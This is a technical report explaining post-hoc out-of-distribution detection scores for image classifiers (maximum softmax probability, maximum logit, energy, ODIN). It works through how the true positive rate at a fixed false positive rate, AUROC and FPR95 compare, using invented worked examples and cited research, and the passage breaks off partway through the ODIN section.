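# Scoring functions for out-of-distribution detection and the true positive rate they allow

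## What is an out-of-distribution score, and how is it judged?

An image classifier sorts images into classes that its developers fixed before training. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network trained on it can return only these ten labels, so it gives one of them even to a photograph of an apple, sometimes with high confidence. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that confidently labels a crab "clapping", although its training set contained nothing related to crabs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of picking out images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, so that the system can set them aside instead of labelling them.

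OOD detection is closely related to several other problems. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace all of them to the closed-set assumption that the images a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training images. Open-set recognition is the most similar to OOD detection and differs mainly in how researchers test it. They split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, whereas for OOD detection they usually keep the training dataset whole and take the unknown images from elsewhere.

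### One image through the network

Call the apple photograph $x$. The network passes it through a series of layers, and the last hidden layer (the penultimate layer) produces a vector $h$ of $N$ numbers, the feature. In a ResNet-18, a common small network, $N$ is 512. A final linear layer turns the feature into one raw number per class, the logit:

$$\ell = W^\top h + b$$

For $C$ classes, $W$ is an $N \times C$ matrix of weights and $b$ a vector of $C$ offsets, both learned in training. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

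$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose the photograph of the apple produces a logit of 5.2 for "frog" and 1.0 for each of the other nine classes. The probability of "frog" is then $e^{5.2} / (e^{5.2} + 9e^{1.0})$, or about 0.88. The ten probabilities sum to one whatever the photograph shows, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

### The score and the threshold

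An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that supplied the training images, and OOD if it does not. A post-hoc score $s(x)$ is a number that one computes from the already trained classifier, without retraining it, to rank images by how familiar they look. The largest softmax probability is the simplest example, and it gives the apple 0.88. A threshold $\lambda$ turns the score into a decision:

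$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } s(x) > \lambda, \quad \text{otherwise reject it.}$$

An accepted image keeps the label that the classifier gave it. What happens to a rejected image depends on the application. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) proposes a system in which a human expert examines rejected images. The paper gives the example of a classifier that separates normal brain scans from scans showing Alzheimer's disease, and that will eventually receive a scan of a patient with some other illness.

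Post-hoc scores are popular because they fit into an existing pipeline, work with many network architectures, and don't change the classifier's accuracy on its own classes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out the first two advantages in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark and code library for the field. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, separate scores that need only the network's response to the image being scored from scores that also need statistics of the training features, which have to be collected after training and stored.

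Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no precise definition of OOD in the earlier literature, so they proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the enlarged successor to the first benchmark. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if we can find a region that holds as close to 100% of its probability as we like and as close to 0% of the training distribution's. By this definition, photographs of cars are OOD for a dataset of animals. Two such distributions have practically no overlap, so in principle a perfect detector exists. A given score may still fail to separate them, because it reduces each image to a single number, and a car and a cat can easily receive the same one.

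### New classes and changed conditions

A mountain is a new class for the CIFAR-10 network, and this kind of change is called semantic shift. Known classes can also appear under changed conditions, such as blur, noise or an unusual style, which is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

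Most work on OOD detection treats an input as ID if it belongs to one of the training classes, even if the image is degraded. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a blurry image of a dog as ID, and *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same rule on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle such an image. *DisCoPatch* (2025), however, counts corrupted images from the training classes as OOD. Either choice can be sensible, depending on whether the classifier still works on the altered image. Heavy noise may make the classifier's answer worthless even though the image still shows a dog.

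The standard benchmarks mainly test new classes. They take one whole dataset as ID and pair it with other datasets that share no classes with it, some close to the training classes (near-OOD) and some plainly different (far-OOD). A good result on such a pair is therefore little evidence of how a detector handles fog or a dirty lens. Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder version, which they call full-spectrum detection. It adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the ID side, and the detector should accept them all. The corrupted images cover 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Every current approach had serious difficulty with this setting. Below, OOD means images of classes absent from training unless otherwise stated.

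### Counting errors on ten images

Here are ten invented scores, five for ID images and five for OOD images, sorted from high to low.

| Image | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| truck | ID | 0.98 |
| airplane | ID | 0.95 |
| ship | ID | 0.91 |
| apple | OOD | 0.88 |
| mountain | OOD | 0.80 |
| horse | ID | 0.72 |
| bottle | OOD | 0.61 |
| bird | ID | 0.55 |
| lamp | OOD | 0.40 |
| handwritten digit | OOD | 0.30 |

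The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID images that the threshold accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD images that it wrongly accepts:

$$\text{TPR}(\lambda) = P_{x \sim \text{ID}}\big(s(x) > \lambda\big), \qquad \text{FPR}(\lambda) = P_{x \sim \text{OOD}}\big(s(x) > \lambda\big)$$

At a threshold of 0.90, the classifier accepts only the truck, the airplane and the ship, so the TPR is 3/5, or 60%, and the FPR is zero. At 0.70, it also accepts the horse but wrongly accepts the apple and the mountain, so the TPR rises to 80% and the FPR to 40%. At 0.50, it accepts all five ID images and three of the OOD images, so the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 60%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

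Neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate (FPR) depends on how common OOD images are, but the number of OOD images wrongly accepted does. At an FPR of 60%, a detector accepts about 6 OOD images from a stream that contains 10, and about 180 from a stream that contains 300.

FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and lower is better. With five ID images, the TPR can only move in steps of 20 points, so reaching 95% means accepting all five. The threshold must therefore be just below the bird's score of 0.55, which gives an FPR95 of 60%.

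AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. In the table, the truck, airplane and ship each score above all five OOD images, the horse above three and the bird above two. That makes 20 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.00. Papers often report AUROC as a percentage.

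The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose another score ranks the apple first, the five ID images next and the remaining four OOD images last. Each ID image again scores above four OOD images on average, so the AUROC is still 0.80, but FPR95 drops from 60% to 20%. An operator who cannot tolerate a single accepted apple would still be worse off, because any threshold that rejects the apple now rejects every ID image too, whereas the original score kept 60% of them. The AUROC doesn't reflect these differences because it averages over all thresholds, while a deployed system uses only one.

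### Signs and positives

Papers differ on whether a high score means ID or OOD, and on which class counts as positive. Wang and colleagues score how OOD an image looks and reject it when the score is above the threshold, but their TPR still refers to ID images. The first OpenOOD benchmark treated ID images as the positives, and version 1.5 switched to OOD images. Gupta and colleagues flag high scores in their general rule but low scores when the score is distance-based.

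Conformal inference is a branch of statistics that uses held-out data to attach error guarantees to a model's outputs. Work in this field mostly treats outliers as the positives. Its null hypothesis is that a new input is ID, so a rejected outlier is a discovery and a rejected ID image is a false alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) follows this convention. Its FPR is the share of ID images that the detector rejects, which is one minus the TPR as defined above.

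| Work | A high score means | Positive class |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OOD | ID |
| Yang and colleagues | ID | ID |
| Zhang and colleagues | OOD | OOD |
| Novello and colleagues | OOD | OOD |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | ID | ID |

The difference doesn't affect AUROC as long as the sign and the positive class change together, because the same pairs count as correctly ordered, but it does affect FPR95. With OOD images as the positives, FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. Catching all five OOD images in the table means rejecting everything at or below the apple's score of 0.88. That also rejects the horse and the bird, so FPR95 is 40%, compared with 60% under the other definition. From here on, this report follows the convention of Vishwakarma and colleagues, in which a higher score always means more ID and ID images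 are the positives.

### Why the threshold comes from ID data alone

Developers usually fix the threshold once, before deployment, at a TPR of 95%. They compute scores for ID images that the network did not train on, without using any OOD images, and find the value that 95% of the scores exceed. With 1,000 ID images, the threshold is the 50th lowest score.

The reason is that ID images are plentiful, as Vishwakarma and colleagues observe, but nobody sees the different kinds of OOD image until the system is in use. Collecting a small OOD sample in advance and checking the FPR on it does not solve the problem, because later OOD images may be of another kind.

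This procedure controls the TPR fairly well. Novello and colleagues, building on earlier statistical work, give the exact distribution of the error that comes from using a finite number of held-out images. They confirmed it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, by drawing 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images each. For a 95% threshold set on 1,000 images, their formula implies that the true TPR is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of the target. This holds only while new ID images resemble the held-out ones. If the lighting gets worse or the lens gets dirty, familiar objects may score lower, and the TPR will then fall below 95% even though the threshold is unchanged.

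The FPR has no such guarantee, because it depends on which OOD images arrive. In the table of ten images, the ID scores alone put the threshold just below 0.55. The FPR at that threshold is zero if the OOD images are all lamps and digits like the two listed, and 100% if they are all apples, mountains and bottles. The score, the threshold and the TPR are the same in both cases. Vishwakarma and colleagues report that thresholds set at 95% TPR can give an FPR between 60% and 96% on the OpenOOD benchmark. The FPR may be lower for other scores and datasets, but an operator who has only ID images cannot tell how high it will be.

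In many of the applications where detection matters most, the usual practice of fixing the TPR also guards against the less harmful mistake. If the system needlessly rejects a brain scan, an expert loses some time, but if it accepts a scan of an unknown disease, the patient gets a wrong diagnosis. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore cap the FPR instead, at 5% for instance, and then accept as many ID images as the score allows under that cap.

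## What is the highest true positive rate a score allows?

If an operator tolerates an FPR of at most $a$, such as 5%, the achievable TPR of a score is the highest TPR that any threshold on that score reaches within that limit. The distributions of the ID and OOD scores determine this value. An algorithm that adjusts the threshold during deployment can approach it, but not exceed it without breaking the FPR limit.

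### From the limit to the formula

Let $F_{\text{ID}}(\lambda)$ be the share of ID images that score at or below $\lambda$, and $F_{\text{OOD}}(\lambda)$ the same share for OOD images. The two rates are then

$$\text{TPR}(\lambda) = 1 - F_{\text{ID}}(\lambda), \qquad \text{FPR}(\lambda) = 1 - F_{\text{OOD}}(\lambda).$$

The FPR is within the limit whenever $F_{\text{OOD}}(\lambda) \geq 1 - a$. The lowest threshold that meets this condition is $q$, the $(1-a)$ quantile of the OOD scores. With a limit of 5%, $q$ is the value that only the top 5% of OOD scores exceed. Any higher threshold also respects the limit, but raising the threshold can only lose ID images. The best choice is therefore $q$ itself:

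$$\text{TPR}_a = 1 - F_{\text{ID}}(q), \qquad q = \min\{\lambda : F_{\text{OOD}}(\lambda) \geq 1 - a\}.$$

Vishwakarma and colleagues also define their target threshold as the lowest one that satisfies the limit. Medical statisticians use the same expression for the ROC curve, with people who have a disease in place of ID images and people without it in place of OOD images (*Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, 2020). The achievable TPR is therefore the height of the ROC curve at an FPR of $a$.

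For the ten invented images from the previous section, a limit of 40% puts $q$ at the bottle's score of 0.61 and gives an achievable TPR of 80%. With a limit of 5%, no OOD image may pass, so $q$ rises to the apple's score of 0.88 and the TPR falls to 60%.

The threshold $q$ depends only on the OOD scores, unlike the usual threshold at 95% TPR. If familiar objects start to score lower, $q$ doesn't change, but the achievable TPR falls.

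### Rescaling a score

Applying a strictly increasing function $\varphi$ to a score, such as multiplying it by ten or taking the logarithm of a positive score, doesn't change its achievable TPR. Since $\varphi(s(x)) > \varphi(\lambda)$ exactly when $s(x) > \lambda$, the new score with threshold $\varphi(\lambda)$ accepts the same images as the old score with threshold $\lambda$. Both scores therefore achieve the same pairs of TPR and FPR.

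Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) also prove the converse in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, one must be a strictly increasing transformation of the other. Detection depends only on how a score ranks images, so converting a score into a well-calibrated probability by such a transformation does not improve detection.

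The transformation must be strictly increasing, and rounding can break this condition. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, any softmax probability above about 0.99999997 rounds to exactly 1. If more than 5% of OOD images score 1, any threshold below 1 exceeds the 5% limit, and a threshold of 1 accepts nothing. The achievable TPR is then zero, even if the unrounded probabilities separated the images well.

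### Scores that follow a normal distribution

Normal distributions make the calculation explicit. Let the ID scores have mean $\mu_{\text{ID}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{ID}}$, and the OOD scores $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{OOD}}$. For a 5% limit, $q$ lies 1.645 standard deviations above the OOD mean, which gives

$$\text{TPR}_{5\%} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{ID}} - \mu_{\text{OOD}} - 1.645\,\sigma_{\text{OOD}}}{\sigma_{\text{ID}}}\right),$$

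where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

To test their adaptive threshold, Vishwakarma and colleagues simulated ID scores with mean 5.5 and OOD scores with mean −6, both with a standard deviation of 4. The lowest threshold that keeps the FPR within 5% is $-6 + 1.645 \times 4$, or about 0.58, and the achievable TPR is $\Phi(1.23)$, or about 89%. Halfway through some of their runs, they moved the OOD mean to −5, which raises the best threshold to about 1.58 and lowers the achievable TPR to $\Phi(0.98)$, or about 84%. Keeping the threshold at 0.58 would still accept 89% of ID images, but the FPR would rise to about 8%.

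When the two standard deviations are equal, only the gap between the means matters, measured in standard deviations.

| Gap between means | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% |

With a 5% limit, even an AUROC of 0.92 means sending more than a third of all familiar images to an expert.

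Real OOD images often come from several sources, and a small group that resembles the training classes can determine the achievable TPR. Suppose that 90% of the OOD images in the simulation keep their mean score of −6, but the other 10% come from a closer group with a mean of 2. The AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.95, but the best threshold rises to about 3.1 and the achievable TPR drops from 89% to 73%. Most of the OOD images above the new threshold belong to the closer group.

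Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) point out in *ASAT* that, for a fixed score, the overlap of the two distributions governs the trade-off between TPR and FPR. They describe the achievable TPR as "inherently capped" if only the threshold adapts.

### Estimating the limit from 1,000 images

An operator doesn't know the OOD distribution and has to estimate $q$ from a sample. If the true FPR at some threshold is $p$, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ independent OOD images is

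$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the true false positive rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so about 95% of such estimates fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. With 100 images the standard error is 2.2 points, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take 47,500 images.

Setting the threshold at the estimated $q$ therefore breaks the 5% limit about half the time. To be 95% confident of staying within the limit, the operator has to choose a threshold that at most 38 of the 1,000 OOD images exceed, instead of 50. In the simulation with an OOD mean of −6, this stricter threshold lowers the expected TPR from 89% to about 87%. The calculation assumes that future OOD images come from the same distribution as the sample and that the operator sets the threshold only once; repeated updates need a wider margin.

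### How AUROC and FPR95 can mislead

For normal scores, the AUROC depends on the gap between the means and on the sum of the two variances. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives a formula that amounts to

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{ID}} - \mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{ID}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{OOD}}^2}}\right).$$

Swapping the ID and OOD standard deviations does not change this value. We can compare three scores that each have an OOD mean of 0 and an ID mean of 2 and differ only in their standard deviations.

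| Score | ID standard deviation | OOD standard deviation | AUROC | FPR95 | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.323 | 0.92 | 19% | 36% |
| B | 1.323 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 64% | 81% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 36% | 64% |

All three have the same AUROC. By FPR95, A is the best and B by far the worst, but with a 5% limit on the FPR, the order is reversed.

The two measures depend on different tails. FPR95 sets the threshold in the lower tail of the ID scores. For A, this tail is short, so the threshold can be as high as $2 - 1.645 \times 0.5$, or about 1.18, and only 19% of OOD images exceed it. For B, the threshold must be about −0.18, which is below the OOD mean, and 64% of OOD images exceed it.

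A 5% limit on the FPR sets the threshold in the upper tail of the OOD scores. This tail is long for A, so the threshold is $1.645 \times 1.323$, or about 2.18, which is above the ID mean of 2. A therefore rejects more than half of ID images. For B, the threshold is only 0.82, and 81% of ID images score above it.

The ROC curves of A and B cross at an FPR of about 14% and a TPR of about 86%. B is the better choice for an operator whose FPR limit is below 14%, and A is better for a higher limit. To choose between them, the operator needs each score's TPR at the application's FPR limit, which neither a published FPR95 nor the AUROC gives.

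### The best possible score

Score A can reach a TPR above 36% without any new information about the images. Its OOD scores are so spread out that very high scores are more typical of OOD images than of ID ones. If the operator accepts only scores between about 1.95 and 2.71, the FPR is still 5%, but the TPR rises to 46%. This is equivalent to using a new score that ranks images by how close their old scores are to 2.33, where ID images are most concentrated relative to OOD images. The new score can allow a different TPR because it is not an increasing transformation of the old one.

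The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, extends this idea to all possible scores. Let $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$ be the probability densities of the two distributions at image $x$. The best score is their ratio,

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)},$$

and no other score has a higher TPR at any limit on the FPR.

The proof starts with a rule that accepts every image whose ratio exceeds a constant $c$, chosen so that the accepted region contains exactly a share $a$ of the OOD distribution. A competing rule must drop some of these images and may add others. The ID probability of the dropped part is more than $c$ times its OOD probability, while the ID probability of the added part is at most $c$ times its OOD probability. The competing rule cannot add more OOD probability than it drops without exceeding the limit $a$, so it cannot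 accept more ID probability than the first rule.

The same ratio gives the highest true positive rate at every limit on the false positive rate, so its ROC curve lies on or above that of any other score, as *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains. The ratio is therefore also best by AUROC and FPR95, so the measures don't conflict as they do when comparing A and B.

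Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply the lemma to OOD detection, treating OOD images as the positives, which inverts the ratio. They stress that the ratio is unrelated to whether the classifier labels an image correctly. They also ranked 14 methods for estimating a classifier's uncertainty, using CIFAR-10 test images that had each been labelled by about fifty people. The ranking by OOD detection was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by detection of avoidable classification errors (0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images). A high achievable TPR is therefore little evidence that the classifier will label the accepted images correctly.

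### Why no score is best for every OOD distribution

The ratio contains the OOD density, which developers don't know in advance. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) use a one-dimensional example to show that perfect knowledge of the ID density is not enough. The ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The OOD inputs also have mean 0 but a much smaller standard deviation, so they cluster where the ID density is highest.

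*FLatS* (2023) gives figures that correspond to an OOD standard deviation of 0.1. The OOD density is ten times the ID density at an input of 0 and practically zero at an input of 1. A score equal to the ID density still ranks 0 as more familiar than 1. The table shows the TPR of two opposite rankings at an FPR of 5%, and adds a case where the OOD inputs are widely spread.

| OOD standard deviation | Inputs near 0 rank highest | Inputs far from 0 rank highest |
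|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 84% |
| 10 | 47% | practically 0% |

Each ranking is optimal for one of the OOD distributions and almost useless for the other, although the ID distribution is the same throughout.

A generative model trained to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 images assigns higher densities to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Zhang and Wischik cite the explanation that SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, as in the one-dimensional example.

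Many scores rest on an implicit assumption about OOD inputs. Ranking by ID density is equivalent to assuming that the OOD density is uniform, and according to *FLatS* most distance-based scores rest on this assumption too. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking by ID density gives the same order as an ideal classifier trained to tell ID images from uniform noise. There is little reason to expect such a classifier to recognise photographs of unfamiliar animals as OOD. Other methods replace the uniform density with one estimated from a large collection of miscellaneous images, which works well to the extent that later OOD images resemble that collection.

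The lemma also doesn't provide a single best score for several possible OOD distributions. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), a paper on searching for new particles in physics data, notes that the lemma covers only a test between two fully specified distributions. If the alternative could be any of several distributions, generally no test is best against all of them. Developers who know how often each kind of OOD image will occur can combine the densities into a mixture and use the ratio for that mixture, but it may not be the best score against each kind separately.

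Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the same difficulty in real networks. They tested a distance-based score on a model trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Restricting the distance to the 32 feature directions that best suited one OOD dataset improved detection on that dataset but made it clearly worse on two others. But the conflict is not always so severe. In the benchmark of Paplhám and colleagues, the 14 methods ranked similarly on near-OOD and far-OOD images, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two rankings.

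### Information that the network discards

Even when ID and OOD images hardly overlap, their features may overlap heavily. Post-hoc scores are usually computed from the feature or the logits, and two images that look nothing alike can have the same feature.

The feature determines the logits, so any score on the logits is also a score on the feature, and the best score on the feature is at least as good as the best score on the logits. The final layer of the CIFAR-10 network maps 512 feature values to 10 logits, so the feature can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting the logits. If ID and OOD images differ only along these directions, no score on the logits can separate them.

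Softmax discards a little more information, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An image whose logits were all 4 higher than the apple's would also get a probability of 0.88 for "frog", but a score computed from the logits could distinguish the two images.

The final layer loses information in some networks but not others. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has 512 feature values and 1,000 logits, so one can normally reconstruct the feature from the logits. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature values, so its final layer discards at least 1,048 directions in feature space. These comparisons concern only the best possible scores, and a simple distance between features may still do worse than a good score on the logits.

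The larger loss may occur before the final layer. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. A distance-based score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features from four ImageNet models to estimate how well any score on those features could perform. Even after training on OOD features, the classifier could not clearly separate ID from OOD inputs on the harder OOD datasets. The paper treats the remaining error as irreducible for all methods that use these features. A linear classifier's errors don't justify that conclusion, since a more flexible classifier might separate the inputs better with a nonlinear boundary.

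## What do the classifier's outputs reveal about an unfamiliar image?

The post-hoc scores that need the least computation use only the logits and softmax probabilities a classifier already computes for every image. They differ in how they turn ten or a thousand outputs into one number, and each ranks a different kind of unfamiliar image too high. Some later methods keep these scores but first change the feature or the image.

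### Maximum softmax probability

The largest softmax probability, which gave the apple 0.88, is the standard baseline:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c$$

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using a classifier's highest softmax probability as the score, after observing that it tends to be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Their CIFAR-10 network separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and from random noise with an AUROC of 97%. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 91% and 88%. Five years later, Salehi and colleagues still described the score as a baseline that is not easy to beat.

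A high probability alone is weak evidence that an image is familiar. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed pure noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted class an average probability of 91%. This probability still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because it was usually even higher for real digits.

The score fails when unfamiliar images also receive probabilities near 1. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the logits gives a probability of 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. If an unfamiliar image produces a feature with large values, the gaps grow roughly in proportion and the probability approaches 1. Earlier theoretical work had shown that networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can become arbitrarily confident far from the training data.

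A classifier's outputs on unfamiliar images also depend on the random seed used in training. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with the usual loss from several seeds had an average AUROC of about 88% against the house numbers in SVHN, with a standard deviation of about 3 points between seeds. Some of the networks labelled house numbers with high confidence, although no CIFAR-10 class resembles a digit.

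### Maximum logit

Familiar images can also score too low. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and a network may be certain that it sees a dog but divide the probability among several breeds. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore used the largest logit:

$$s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_c \ell_c$$

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes is given two images. For a familiar dog, it outputs a logit of 12 for each of four similar breeds and 0 for the other 996 classes. For an unfamiliar object, it outputs a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the other 999. The softmax score, which is the largest probability, is 0.25 for the dog and 0.75 for the object, so it wrongly ranks the object as more familiar. The largest logit is 12 for the dog and 8 for the object, which ranks them correctly.

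The original experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on either ImageNet or Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 categories. For the ImageNet network, switching to the largest logit raised the AUROC against photographs of textures from 80% to 87%. For the Places365 network, the average over five OOD datasets rose from 76% to 86%, but about half of that gain came from computer-generated blobs. Against real scenes from other categories, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 got slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are fairly distinct, the average AUROC barely changed, from 90.08% to 90.22%.

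The maximum logit also works for networks that can assign several labels to one image and so have no softmax. Its weakness is that it has no upper limit. If an unfamiliar image's feature vector doubles in size, its largest logit roughly doubles too, which can rank the image above every familiar one. The softmax score would rank such an image level with confident familiar ones.

### Energy

The energy score combines all the logits:

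$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\ell_c}$$

The term "energy" comes from statistical physics. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy so that familiar images have low values, then use its negative, given here, as the score. The score is a smooth version of the maximum logit, at least as large and at most $\log C$ larger, where $C$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, the difference reaches its maximum of about 2.3 only if all ten logits are equal. Virtual-logit matching later used the energy score as one of its two terms.

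Two images can have the same softmax probabilities but different energy scores. Suppose a network with three classes gives one image the logits (10, 2, 1) and another the logits (5, −3, −4). Each logit of the second image is exactly 5 lower, so both images have a largest probability of about 0.9995, but their energy scores are about 10 and 5.

Liu and colleagues give a real pair from a CIFAR-10 network. A CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The paper explains the difference with an identity:

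$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the useful difference.

In the original experiment, which tested a CIFAR-10 network on six OOD datasets, replacing the softmax score with energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On textures, FPR95 improved from 59% to 53% while AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, so the two ROC curves must cross. The drop in AUROC is too large to come only from the part of the curve where both scores accept at least 95% of ID images, so the softmax score must have the higher TPR at some FPR below 53%. The published figures don't show whether it also does at an FPR of 5%, a limit that an operator might set.

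Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is "theoretically aligned" with the probability density of the inputs. If we define a density proportional to $e^{s_{\text{energy}}(x)}$, then ranking by energy is the same as ranking by that density. But the same construction works for almost any score, and ordinary training doesn't fit this density to the training images. The usual loss for an image of class $y$ is

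$$-\ell_y + \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\ell_c},$$

and adding the same number to all its logits leaves the loss unchanged.

The paper responds that training still tends to raise the energy score of ID images, because it raises the correct logit, which dominates the sum. This is plausible for images that the network already classifies correctly. A small gradient step on the logits changes the energy score in proportion to $p_y - \sum_c p_c^2$, which is never negative when the correct class has the largest probability. However, this argument doesn't show that the scores of unfamiliar images stay low.

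### When does it matter what softmax discards?

Softmax discards the average logit and keeps everything else. Averaging $\log p_c = \ell_c - s_{\text{energy}}$ over the classes gives

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \ell_c \;-\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c.$$

In the three-class example, the second term adds about 5.67 to both scores. The whole difference between the scores, 10 and 5, comes from the average logits, which are 4.33 and −0.67.

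In many trained networks, the average logit is nearly the same for every image, familiar or not. For one training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is $(p_c - y_c)h$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the $y_c$ each sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes, and learning from images never changes the sum of the class weights. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights a little at each step, drives this sum towards zero. As the sum shrinks, the average logit depends less on the image. Two images with the logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4), whose averages differ by 5, would therefore not occur in such a network.

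Energy can still do better than the softmax score there, but for a different reason. The largest probability depends mostly on how far the top logit is above the next-largest ones, while energy depends mostly on how far it is above the average logit. Either can be computed from the probabilities, provided the very small ones are stored accurately. The average logit, which softmax discards, matters more in networks trained without weight decay, or too briefly for weight decay to take effect.

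### ODIN: temperature and a changed image

ODIN gets more out of softmax by changing both the function and its input. It first divides the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$p_c(x; T) = \frac{e^{\ell_c / T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\ell_j / T}}$$

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) often used a temperature of 1,000. They noticed that a familiar image can have a strong second choice. A photograph of a dog may also produce a high logit for "cat" and much lower logits for vehicles, whereas an unfamiliar image may have one high logit and the rest close together. Two invented images with four classes illustrate this difference.

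| Image | Logits | Score at $T = 1$ | Score at $T = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar dog | 10, 7, −8, −9 | 0.953 | 0.2525 |
| unfamiliar object | 6, −2, −2, −2 | 0.999 | 0.2515 |

At a temperature of 1, the cat logit lowers the dog's score below the object's. At 1,000, the dog correctly scores higher. The two scores are very close, but only their ranking affects detection.

At high temperatures, the score depends almost entirely on the average lead of the top logit over the others, which is 13.3 for the dog and 8 for the object. If the average logit is the same for every image, this gives the same ranking as the maximum logit. Raising the temperature further has little effect, and Liang and colleagues saw the benefit level off above about 100. Liu and colleagues, however, found that higher temperatures made energy scores harder to separate, so they kept $T = 1$.

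The second step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_c p_c(x; T)\big)$$

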